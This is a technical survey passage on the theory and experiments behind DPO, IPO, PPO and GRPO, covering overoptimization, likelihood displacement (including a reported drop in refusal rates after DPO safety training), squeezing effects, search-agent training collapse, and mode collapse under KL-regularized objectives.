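*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) proves that every policy RLHF can reach by optimizing a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach some of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. In the paper's example, three answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this policy because its optimum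 multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor, so the third answer's probability stays at zero.

The example relies on the third answer having a reference probability of exactly zero, which no response has in practice because language models give every token some probability. If the third answer started at one in a million, a reward model that badly overrated it could lead RLHF to the same policy. PPO and DPO still differ even without the zero, because PPO samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty acts on responses that the policy produces. The DPO loss never evaluates those responses. In a small test by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

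This problem can also occur when preferences are uncertain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example in which A beats B once and B beats A once. The loss is minimized by an even split between A and B, but also by a policy that gives both zero probability and always produces a third answer. IPO doesn't help, since its loss also depends only on the gap within each pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already noted that IPO limits the ratio between two responses without keeping either one close to its reference probability. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state more generally that a policy that minimizes the DPO loss still does so after any redistribution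 of probability among responses outside the data.

DPO also failed badly in some of Xu and colleagues' larger experiments. On a safety dataset, Llama-2-7B gave safe responses 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on freshly generated responses raised it to 99.9%, though the answers were less helpful than PPO's. We would expect these gains if poor coverage of the model's own outputs caused much of the problem.

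A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of competitive programming problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. Much of its output after DPO was meaningless code. The preference pairs compared correct programs with incorrect ones, so the labels were about as certain as labels can be. Azar's argument and the coverage argument both predict problems in this setting, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

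### The test on language models

In June 2024, Rafailov and colleagues published the broadest test of the forecast. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons of summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. SLiC's loss is zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset, after one epoch (a full pass through the data) and at four earlier checkpoints.

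For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. A curve that earlier researchers fitted to RLHF runs also fit this pattern well. In runs with weak penalties, the win rate typically peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1B models reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately. Experiments with a Gemma model and a dialogue dataset showed similar patterns.

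IPO did better, as Azar and colleagues had forecast. It was less prone to decline and reached lower KL divergences at the same $\beta$. The 6.9B model hardly declined at all under IPO, but the smaller models still deteriorated. Part of IPO's advantage is nearly automatic. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues used, the loss stops widening the gap when $\beta$ times the gap equals 1, while DPO's gradient still has more than half its initial strength at that point. IPO therefore moves the model less far from the reference model than DPO does at the same $\beta$, so its smaller rate of decline is more informative than its lower KL divergence.

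### Why $\beta$ still worked

Read literally, the limiting argument implies that $\beta$ should make no difference on data with one label per pair. But in the 2024 runs, the KL divergence at the end of training clearly depended on $\beta$ for every loss.

Fisch and colleagues give the short answer, which is that $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate optimum but can't change the destination. A simplified calculation shows how much slowing this involves. Suppose A always beats B, and the gap $\Delta = s(A) - s(B)$ is the only thing training can adjust. Gradient descent on the DPO loss then widens it at the rate

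$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

After 100,000 steps of size 0.01, the gap is about 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, 6.9 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.2 at $\beta = 10$. The $\beta = 10$ run would need roughly $10^{30}$ steps to reach 6.9. No one will ever train a model for that long, so in this example $\beta$ effectively controls the gap in practice, even though the optimum doesn't depend on it.

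Real optimizers rescale their steps, so these numbers don't apply to them, but Hu and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity all restrict the policies training can reach, and the reference model still matters within those restrictions. The restrictions also break the proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. When Hu and colleagues added the same weight penalty to both methods in a three-answer problem, the policies moved further apart as the penalty grew.

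The finite-data argument, at least on its own, can't explain why quality peaked and began to fall so early. A quarter of the way through the first epoch, the model has seen each comparison at most once, so every update uses new labels. On average, new labels reflect the true shares, say 80% to 20%, for which DPO's optimum is finite. The extreme optimum arises when training revisits a fixed set of labels.

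Rafailov and colleagues focus instead on responses without preference labels. They trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two short sequences, and training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. In the summarization runs, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at telling preferred from dispreferred summaries tracked the win rate among models of the same size. Both measures cover only recorded pairs, so they could keep improving while the model's own summaries got worse.

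### Later comparisons

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that lowering the DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. They also calculated how often Pythia-2.8B should beat its starting point if each method reached its target distribution, and compared this with the win rates of trained models. On a dataset of assistant conversations, DPO matched the calculation when the penalty was strong and fell short when it was weak. Azar's analysis also gives most cause for concern when the penalty is weak, but Zhang and Ranganath did not test whether unbounded rewards caused the shortfall.

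RLHF also fell well short, and replacing its learned reward model with the judge that did the scoring did not improve it. Across the RLHF variants tested, the final training loss predicted the win rate far better than $\beta$ or the choice of transform did. This is a problem for any forecast based on the optimum alone, since the transform is what distinguishes IPO's target from DPO's.

The evidence that an explicit reward model protects the policy is mixed. Fisch and colleagues trained policies to match the finite reward gaps of a separate reward model. They selected summarization data in which longer summaries won no more than half the time, contrary to the scoring model's bias towards length. On this data, the policies beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary helpfulness data, they did only slightly better than DPO, beating the starting model 65.6% of the time compared with 64.2%. Even that advantage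 could come from the reward model's better generalization rather than its bounded rewards.

Some recent papers build on the 2023 argument without retesting it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts IPO on the grounds that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit optimum to study how the choice of training responses affects the policy.

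### How good the forecast was

In October 2023, Azar and colleagues warned that overfitting could be a substantial problem for large language models and named the cause, but they did not run experiments on such models. Rafailov and colleagues published such experiments eight months later. Practitioners may have noticed DPO runs deteriorating before the warning, but the derivation did not need any such observation to choose an assumption or set a parameter. It relied almost entirely on the objective, and the only fact it required about the data was that most pairs have very few labels.

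The most specific prediction that Azar and colleagues got right was that DPO would overfit more than IPO. Their claim that $\beta$ has no effect holds at the optimum, but it did not hold in ordinary training runs. Their analysis also did not predict the timing of the peak or the greater fragility of small models. IPO's rewards are bounded, so its own decline needs another explanation.

The 2024 theorems suggest what that cause might be, but they deserve less credit as predictions. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier observations of preferred responses losing probability, so their result explains that failure after the fact. Xu and colleagues published their theorem and experiments together, so it is unclear which came first. A developer who read only the 2023 paper would have had good reason to cap the reward gap or stop training early, but no particular reason to check what the model was writing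 outside the labelled pairs.

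## Falling probability of preferred responses

DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the preferred response starts at a log-probability of −2.0 and the dispreferred one at −2.5, and training moves them to −4.0 and −7.0. The gap widens from 0.5 to 3.0. If the starting model is the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The two responses' combined probability drops from 0.217 to 0.019, and the lost 0.20 or so goes to other responses.

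In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as the training loss decreases. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The arithmetic also applies to IPO, SLiC and any other loss that depends only on the gap. It proves that displacement is possible, but it doesn't establish whether training will cause it or which responses will gain probability.

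### How a training step can lower the preferred response

The preferred response can become less likely even though each DPO step pushes it up, because the same parameters determine both responses' probabilities. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A small step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

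$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The gap between the responses grows in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The preferred response still loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_l$ to be longer. For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the preferred log-probability falls at rate 1, the dispreferred one falls at rate 3, and the gap grows at rate 2.

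The preferred response never loses probability in the simplest model, where each response is a single token and training can adjust every token's *logit* (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) separately. The expression above then equals $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$, which is positive unless the preferred token already has probability 1. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a linear model whose representation of the prompt stays fixed. An analyst who combined the DPO loss with either model would have predicted that preferred responses always gain probability. To predict displacement, the analyst would have needed to consider how a real network shares parameters between responses.

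### Observations before theory

Nobody seems to have predicted the effect before researchers saw it. DPO appeared in May 2023. In February 2024, Pal and colleagues reported in *Smaug* that the probability of preferred responses was falling, and they proposed an extra loss term to prevent it. Five more groups reported the same effect in April and May.

Razin and colleagues review several explanations that these early papers offered for the fall. Pal and colleagues attributed it to pairs of responses that differ in only a few places. Tajwar and colleagues also suspected similar responses, as well as limited model capacity and interference between training examples. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues pointed to the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024) published a fuller theory in July, in *Learning Dynamics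 of LLM Finetuning*, and Razin and colleagues followed in October.

All of these theories explained the falling probability of preferred responses after it had been observed, so on that point they are retrodictions. Even the October theory's central idea, that similar responses cause the problem, had already circulated informally. The theories could still count as predicting new consequences, such as which pairs cause the fall or which remedies work.

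### Hidden embeddings and the CHES score

To choose its next token, a language model first uses a large network to turn the text so far into a vector $h$, the *hidden embedding*. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, the *unembedding* $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $h \cdot W_z$. Razin and colleagues simplify the model by ignoring the network and letting training adjust each hidden embedding directly, along with the unembeddings. They study gradient descent with very small steps.

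For single-token responses, the preferred token's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$m - \big(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)\big)\, W_{y_w} \!\cdot W_{y_l} - \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi(z)\; W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$$

where $m$ collects terms that are never negative. The preferred token is therefore more likely to lose probability if its unembedding is similar to the dispreferred token's. It also tends to lose if other likely tokens lie in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The further a token lies in that direction, the more its log-probability gains.

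A small example shows how the probability can end up on a token with the opposite meaning. Suppose each unembedding is a single fixed number: 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Constants that training doesn't change set their starting probabilities to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction $-1 - (-2) = +1$. When it has moved by 1, the logits have changed by +2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to 46, as the developer wanted, but the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.85 to 0.30, and that of "Yes" has risen from 0.10 to 0.70.

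For longer responses, the result also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Each pair of positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2, and Razin and colleagues found that these were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined. They set them all to 1 and obtained the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h_{x,\, y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l = \sum_{k} h_{x,\, y_{l,<k}}$$

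Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt followed by the first $k-1$ tokens of the preferred response. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with the sign reversed and sums of hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means more expected displacement.

Response length strongly affects the score. If $H_l$ is twice $H_w$, the score is $\|H_w\|^2$; if it is half of $H_w$, the score is $-\tfrac12\|H_w\|^2$. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so pairs with a long dispreferred response tend to score high.

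To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, then took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They ran DPO separately on each group, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On the UltraFeedback dataset, groups with higher scores always had more displacement, for every model. Preferred responses gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a lot in the high-scoring ones. Edit distance, the similarity measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not identify the harmful pairs.

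This is the theory's most impressive success, because the score ranks the pairs before any DPO training. But computing the score requires running the specific model on the dataset, so the prediction is model-aware. The choice to set the coefficients to 1 also relied on measurements from the same models and datasets, though not of the displacement itself.

### From "No" to "Yes", and from refusing to complying

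Razin and colleagues also looked for displacement in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model gave a one-token answer indicating whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
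|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants; "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah"; variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never"; variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

The experiment used one prompt and one-token answers, so interference between training examples or between tokens in a response can't have caused the falls. Models without the initial fine-tuning showed similar falls, as did models trained with IPO. Llama-3-8B had the largest fall in the table, but it is the least worrying because the model only switched to other ways of writing "Yes".

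The same problem can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model generated two responses and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. After training on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts.

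In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Pairs with two responses of the same kind also tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each.

This suggested keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates. The main alternative was to keep all the pairs and add a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Adding this term also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The theory covers both remedies, so the supervised term's success is not evidence against it. Filtering worked when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. A developer who uses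 this method therefore has to discard at least 85% of the data. Given how the scores split, dropping pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals might give much of the same benefit without any calculations on embeddings.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland proposed a different mechanism, which they call the *squeezing effect*. They analysed how one training step on one example changes the probability of any other response. The change depends on the loss gradient for the training example, on how similarly the network processes the two texts, and on the probabilities the model currently assigns. They found the squeezing effect when they applied this analysis to training steps that lower a response's probability.

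Pushing down a token with probability $p$, using step size $\eta$, lowers its logit by $\eta(1-p)$ and raises every other token's logit by $\eta$ times that token's current probability, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with $\eta = 1$. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The last token could lose at most 0.01, so nearly all of the top token's gain of about 0.10 came from the two middle tokens.

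To look for this in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked preferred and dispreferred responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of them lost probability during DPO. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The average log-probability of these token sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The sequences aren't necessarily sensible answers, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that growing confidence in them could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

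Razin and colleagues object that squeezing alone can't make the preferred response less likely in the setting where Ren and Sutherland derived the effect. DPO raises the preferred token's logit while lowering the dispreferred token's, and the effects on the other logits cancel. If the third token in the example is the preferred one, its logit rises by 1, the last token's falls by 1, and the other two stay the same. The preferred token's probability then rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

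Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accepts this for a single step but replies that the pushes cancel only when both follow the same text. Once two responses diverge, most downward pushes have no matching upward push, and the squeezing can accumulate over long responses and many examples. In a simulation with a 16-token vocabulary, upward pushes alone flattened the model's predictions, while equal numbers of upward and downward pushes sharpened them. Squeezing therefore probably contributes to displacement in long responses, but it doesn't explain the one-token experiments.

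Ren and Sutherland's theory also implies that squeezing is worst when the dispreferred response is already improbable, so they recommend fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before starting DPO. ChatGPT favoured the model trained this way over one with the usual fine-tuning 47% of the time before DPO and 69% of the time after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. Few people would think of training a model on the worse answers before DPO, so this success is better evidence for the theory than the theory's explanation of the original observation.

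The refusal experiment fits the theory less well. The models had generated both responses themselves, so the dispreferred ones were not especially improbable, yet refusal rates still collapsed. Later papers develop the squeezing account further. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. It locates the fault in DPO's failure to shrink their gradients enough, rather than in preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply. It treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, although the one-token experiments suggest that displacement can occur without squeezing.

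### Does the theory transfer to GRPO?

GRPO maximizes the reward for checked answers, so its objective, unlike DPO's loss, gets worse if correct answers as a whole become less likely. The arithmetic that permits displacement under DPO therefore doesn't apply to GRPO. The gradient argument still applies, because GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, which may share most of their text with correct ones.

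*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends the embedding analysis to GRPO and defines *lazy likelihood displacement* as a fall, or only a negligible rise, in the log-probability of a correct response. To measure it, the researchers sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, made a single GRPO update, recorded the change for the correct answers, and restored the original model before the next question. Many correct answers barely became more likely, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a significant share became less likely. When the researchers removed the updates that push down incorrect answers, the log-probability of most of the correct answers that had gained least rose much more.

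The extended theory includes a counterpart of CHES for groups of answers, and predicts that the correct answers to the highest-scoring questions will gain the least probability. Among 57 competition questions, the ten with the highest scores included five of the ten with the smallest gains, whereas a random ranking would average 1.75. With a second model and 47 questions, the overlap was six out of ten, against 2.1 for a random ranking. Neither result matches the perfect ordering that CHES achieved with DPO, but that test used averages over hundreds of pairs, which makes a clean ordering easier to obtain.

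The wrong answers responsible were often nearly right. One question asked how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly, then omitted 29 at the last step and gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every token in that answer, including the correct steps. Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty on the tokens that, according to their theory, most harmed correct answers. Correct answers then gained more probability than under ordinary GRPO, and more than when the penalty was reduced on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

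Accuracy improved only slightly, with the average score on five benchmarks rising by between 0.8 and 2.4 percentage points across four Qwen models trained on the same mathematics dataset. For the model with the smallest gain, one additional correct answer on a 30-question competition accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.8 points. The likelihood measurements are stronger evidence than these gains that the theory transfers. Ren and Sutherland both co-wrote the GRPO paper, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

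### Collapse in search agents

Training agents that answer questions by querying a search engine, sometimes several times, is a harder test for GRPO. The runs often collapse, with the reward suddenly dropping to zero. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (December 2025) attribute this to lazy likelihood displacement. They trained four Qwen models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and every GRPO run collapsed within 300 steps.

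They describe three phases in a typical run. At first, the reward rose while the probability of correct responses hardly changed. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After that, the probability fell quickly, the gradients grew very large, and training broke down. In a separate measurement between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of correct responses on more than half of the questions tested.

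The theory suggests why search makes the problem worse. A wrong final answer can follow a good first query, and GRPO penalizes both. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. The search results are also unlike the model's own writing, which lowers the probability of whatever it writes next. Improbable wrong responses produce larger gradients, so the decline can reinforce itself.

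Deng and colleagues then added a penalty that applies only when a response has an average or better reward and one of its queries or answers becomes less likely. A very weak penalty delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a stronger one prevented it. The average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.350 to 0.480 for the 7B base model and from 0.312 to 0.360 for the 3B base model. A variant that also encouraged more searching raised the 3B score to 0.440. The abstract gives the improvement from 0.312 to 0.440 as 45.2%, but these averages imply 41%.

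The baseline scores came from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse, so the gains don't simply reflect a comparison with broken models. Whether displacement causes the collapse is less clear. The penalty prevents correct responses from losing probability, but it also limits how far each update can change the policy, which alone might stabilize training. Other researchers have blamed the collapse on small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The gradient theory explains why search agents would be especially vulnerable, but agents were already collapsing before anyone applied it to them, so it wasn't used to predict the failure.

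### When a falling probability is harmless

Some fall in probability is unavoidable even when training goes perfectly. Take responses drawn from the reference model and average the change in their log-probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The right-hand side is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before DPO. If the fine-tuned model matches the distribution of those responses, their average log-probability must fall as soon as DPO changes the model's distribution. In the earlier two-answer example, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ raises the right answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.45, while the average log-probability of the reference model's answers falls by 0.29. This effect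 could explain a modest decline after fine-tuning, but not why "Yes" replaced "No".

Higher probabilities for correct responses don't guarantee better performance. When Deng and colleagues trained a mathematics model without lowering the probability of any response, its average benchmark score was 1.3 points lower than with ordinary GRPO. The search agents' reward rose for dozens of steps while their correct responses became less likely. This can happen if the policy spreads its probability over more correct responses, each individually rarer. Ren accepts that displacement may not directly harm final performance, but is more concerned about the instability it introduces. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that displacement is often benign there.

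The harm from this fall in probability depends partly on how many other good responses exist. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any probability they lose goes to wrong ones. Several early reports found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. But having many good alternatives does not guarantee safety. A model can refuse a request in many ways, yet Llama-3-8B-Instruct still began to comply.

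Displacement also occurs on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell sharply. Razin and colleagues give a formula for which full-length responses gain probability, but its coefficients can have either sign, and they could not say in general what kinds of response will gain. A developer who records only the probability of preferred responses would see a fall both when a model switches from "Yes" to "yes" and when it switches from refusing to complying. To tell the two apart, the developer has to sample the model's responses and read them.

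## Mode collapse: whether loss of variety follows from the objective

Mode collapse occurs when a language model keeps giving one or a few responses to a prompt that has many acceptable ones. For example, a model asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee tells almost the same joke each time. The loss of variety matters in fiction, in searches for new drug molecules, and in mathematics problems where a model gets several attempts.

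Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that maximizing reward alone leads to mode collapse. In October 2025, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argued in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum often lacks variety even with a KL penalty, the obvious safeguard. Researchers had been reporting lost variety for years by then, so the paper's derivation explains a known phenomenon, but it also has consequences that nobody had tested.

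### The ratio between two responses

The target distribution shifts each response's log-probability from its reference value by $s_{\pi^*}(y) = r(y)/\beta - \log Z$. $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the shifts of two responses differ by

$$s_{\pi^*}(y_1) - s_{\pi^*}(y_2) = \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.01$ the right-hand side is 10, so the better response is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the factor exceeds $10^{43}$.

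If the rewards are equal, the two shifts are equal and $\beta$ drops out of the ratio of the two probabilities. A response that is 100 times as likely as another under the reference model is still 100 times as likely under the target distribution, however strong the penalty. This is the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the reference model gives the common one with probability 20% and the rare one with probability 0.2%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, their optimal probabilities approach 99% and 1%. The rare answer becomes about five times as likely as before, although a user will still almost always see the common one. The objective removes the wrong answers but leaves the ratio between the correct ones unchanged, so variety among them does not fall. "Designed to mode collapse" therefore fits the case of unequal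 rewards better than this one.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, the formula gives the value of $\beta$ at which the more likely response switches from one to the other. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens. One good token had reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had reward 1 and −5.95. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$. The first token was more likely under the trained policy at $\beta = 0.15$, and the second was more likely at $\beta = 0.10$.

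### Preference collapse and typicality bias

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of labellers prefer the first response. At $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy turns this near tie into odds of 22,000 to 1. Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this effect *preference collapse*. Minority preferences almost disappear from the policy, even if the reward model has captured them perfectly.

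For example, suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. The optimal odds of A over B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. B gets 40% of the probability at $\beta = 1$, 31% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.7% at $\beta = 0.1$. The probability of B at $\beta = 1$ matches the share of people who prefer it because the reference probabilities are equal. If the reference model instead makes A nine times as likely as B, B gets only 7% at $\beta = 1$.

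Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. If the bonus has a weight of exactly 1, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which gives A 60% and B 40%. A weight of 0.1 would bring B back down to 1.7%. Matching the labellers suits some questions better than others. If 60% of people prefer the correct answer to a factual question, a developer would rather the model gave it every time.

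Annotators can also create reward gaps between responses of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of mode collapse to *typicality bias*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their finding that annotators tend to favour responses with higher probability under base models, even when the responses are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias, because the reward model is learning a preference that people really have.

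A short calculation shows how this interacts with the objective. Suppose the reward is a response's quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for typical text, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The target distribution becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and a probability ratio of 100 to 1 between two equally good responses becomes 10,000 to 1. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the exponent is 11 and the ratio becomes $10^{22}$ to 1. A slight preference for familiar text is therefore enough to remove unusual responses when the penalty is weak. Predicting this kind of collapse requires measuring $\alpha$ as well as using the formula, because $\alpha$ depends on the labellers.

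Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *verbalized sampling*, which requires no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of prompting a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A program then draws one joke from the list according to those probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers per question, the simple request reached 92.4% coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 89.3% with Llama and 77.6% with GPT-4o, and a reworded version reached 93.8% and 87.2%. These models evidently retain much of the variety and produce it when asked, but asking for probabilities seems to add little. A successful prompt also would not show that annotators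 caused the collapse, because it could recover variety that training had suppressed for some other reason.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't consistently reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than the data they imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

### A theorem that the KL penalty prevents collapse

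*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It trains one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, with KL and entropy terms in both objectives. An appendix uses the same formula for $\pi^*$ to prove that these terms prevent mode collapse. The exponential factor is always positive, so if the reference model gives every response some probability, the target distribution does too.

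Both results are correct because they use different definitions of collapse. Juneja and colleagues consider a policy to have avoided collapse if every response has a nonzero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward response to have a high probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.01$, the less favoured of two responses has a probability of about 0.0045%. The policy avoids collapse under the first definition, but a user would need about 22,000 samples on average to see that response once. Juneja and colleagues also note that the policy concentrates on the best actions as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

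The guarantee also requires finite rewards, so it doesn't cover DPO on unanimous labels, where the implied reward gap is infinite. The stricter definition is better for a developer worried about repetitive output, because a response can have positive probability and still be too rare for anyone to notice.

### Why forward KL is not an automatic cure

A common explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF penalizes the *reverse KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which textbooks describe as mode-seeking. They describe the *forward KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, as mass-covering.

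These descriptions come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two separate peaks. Minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve. If it can represent both peaks, the two divergences reach their minimum of zero at the same policy, which covers both peaks.

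The KL penalty in RLHF also measures distance from the reference model, not from the target distribution. Switching its direction therefore changes what the target distribution is. Provided that the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a forward KL penalty is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

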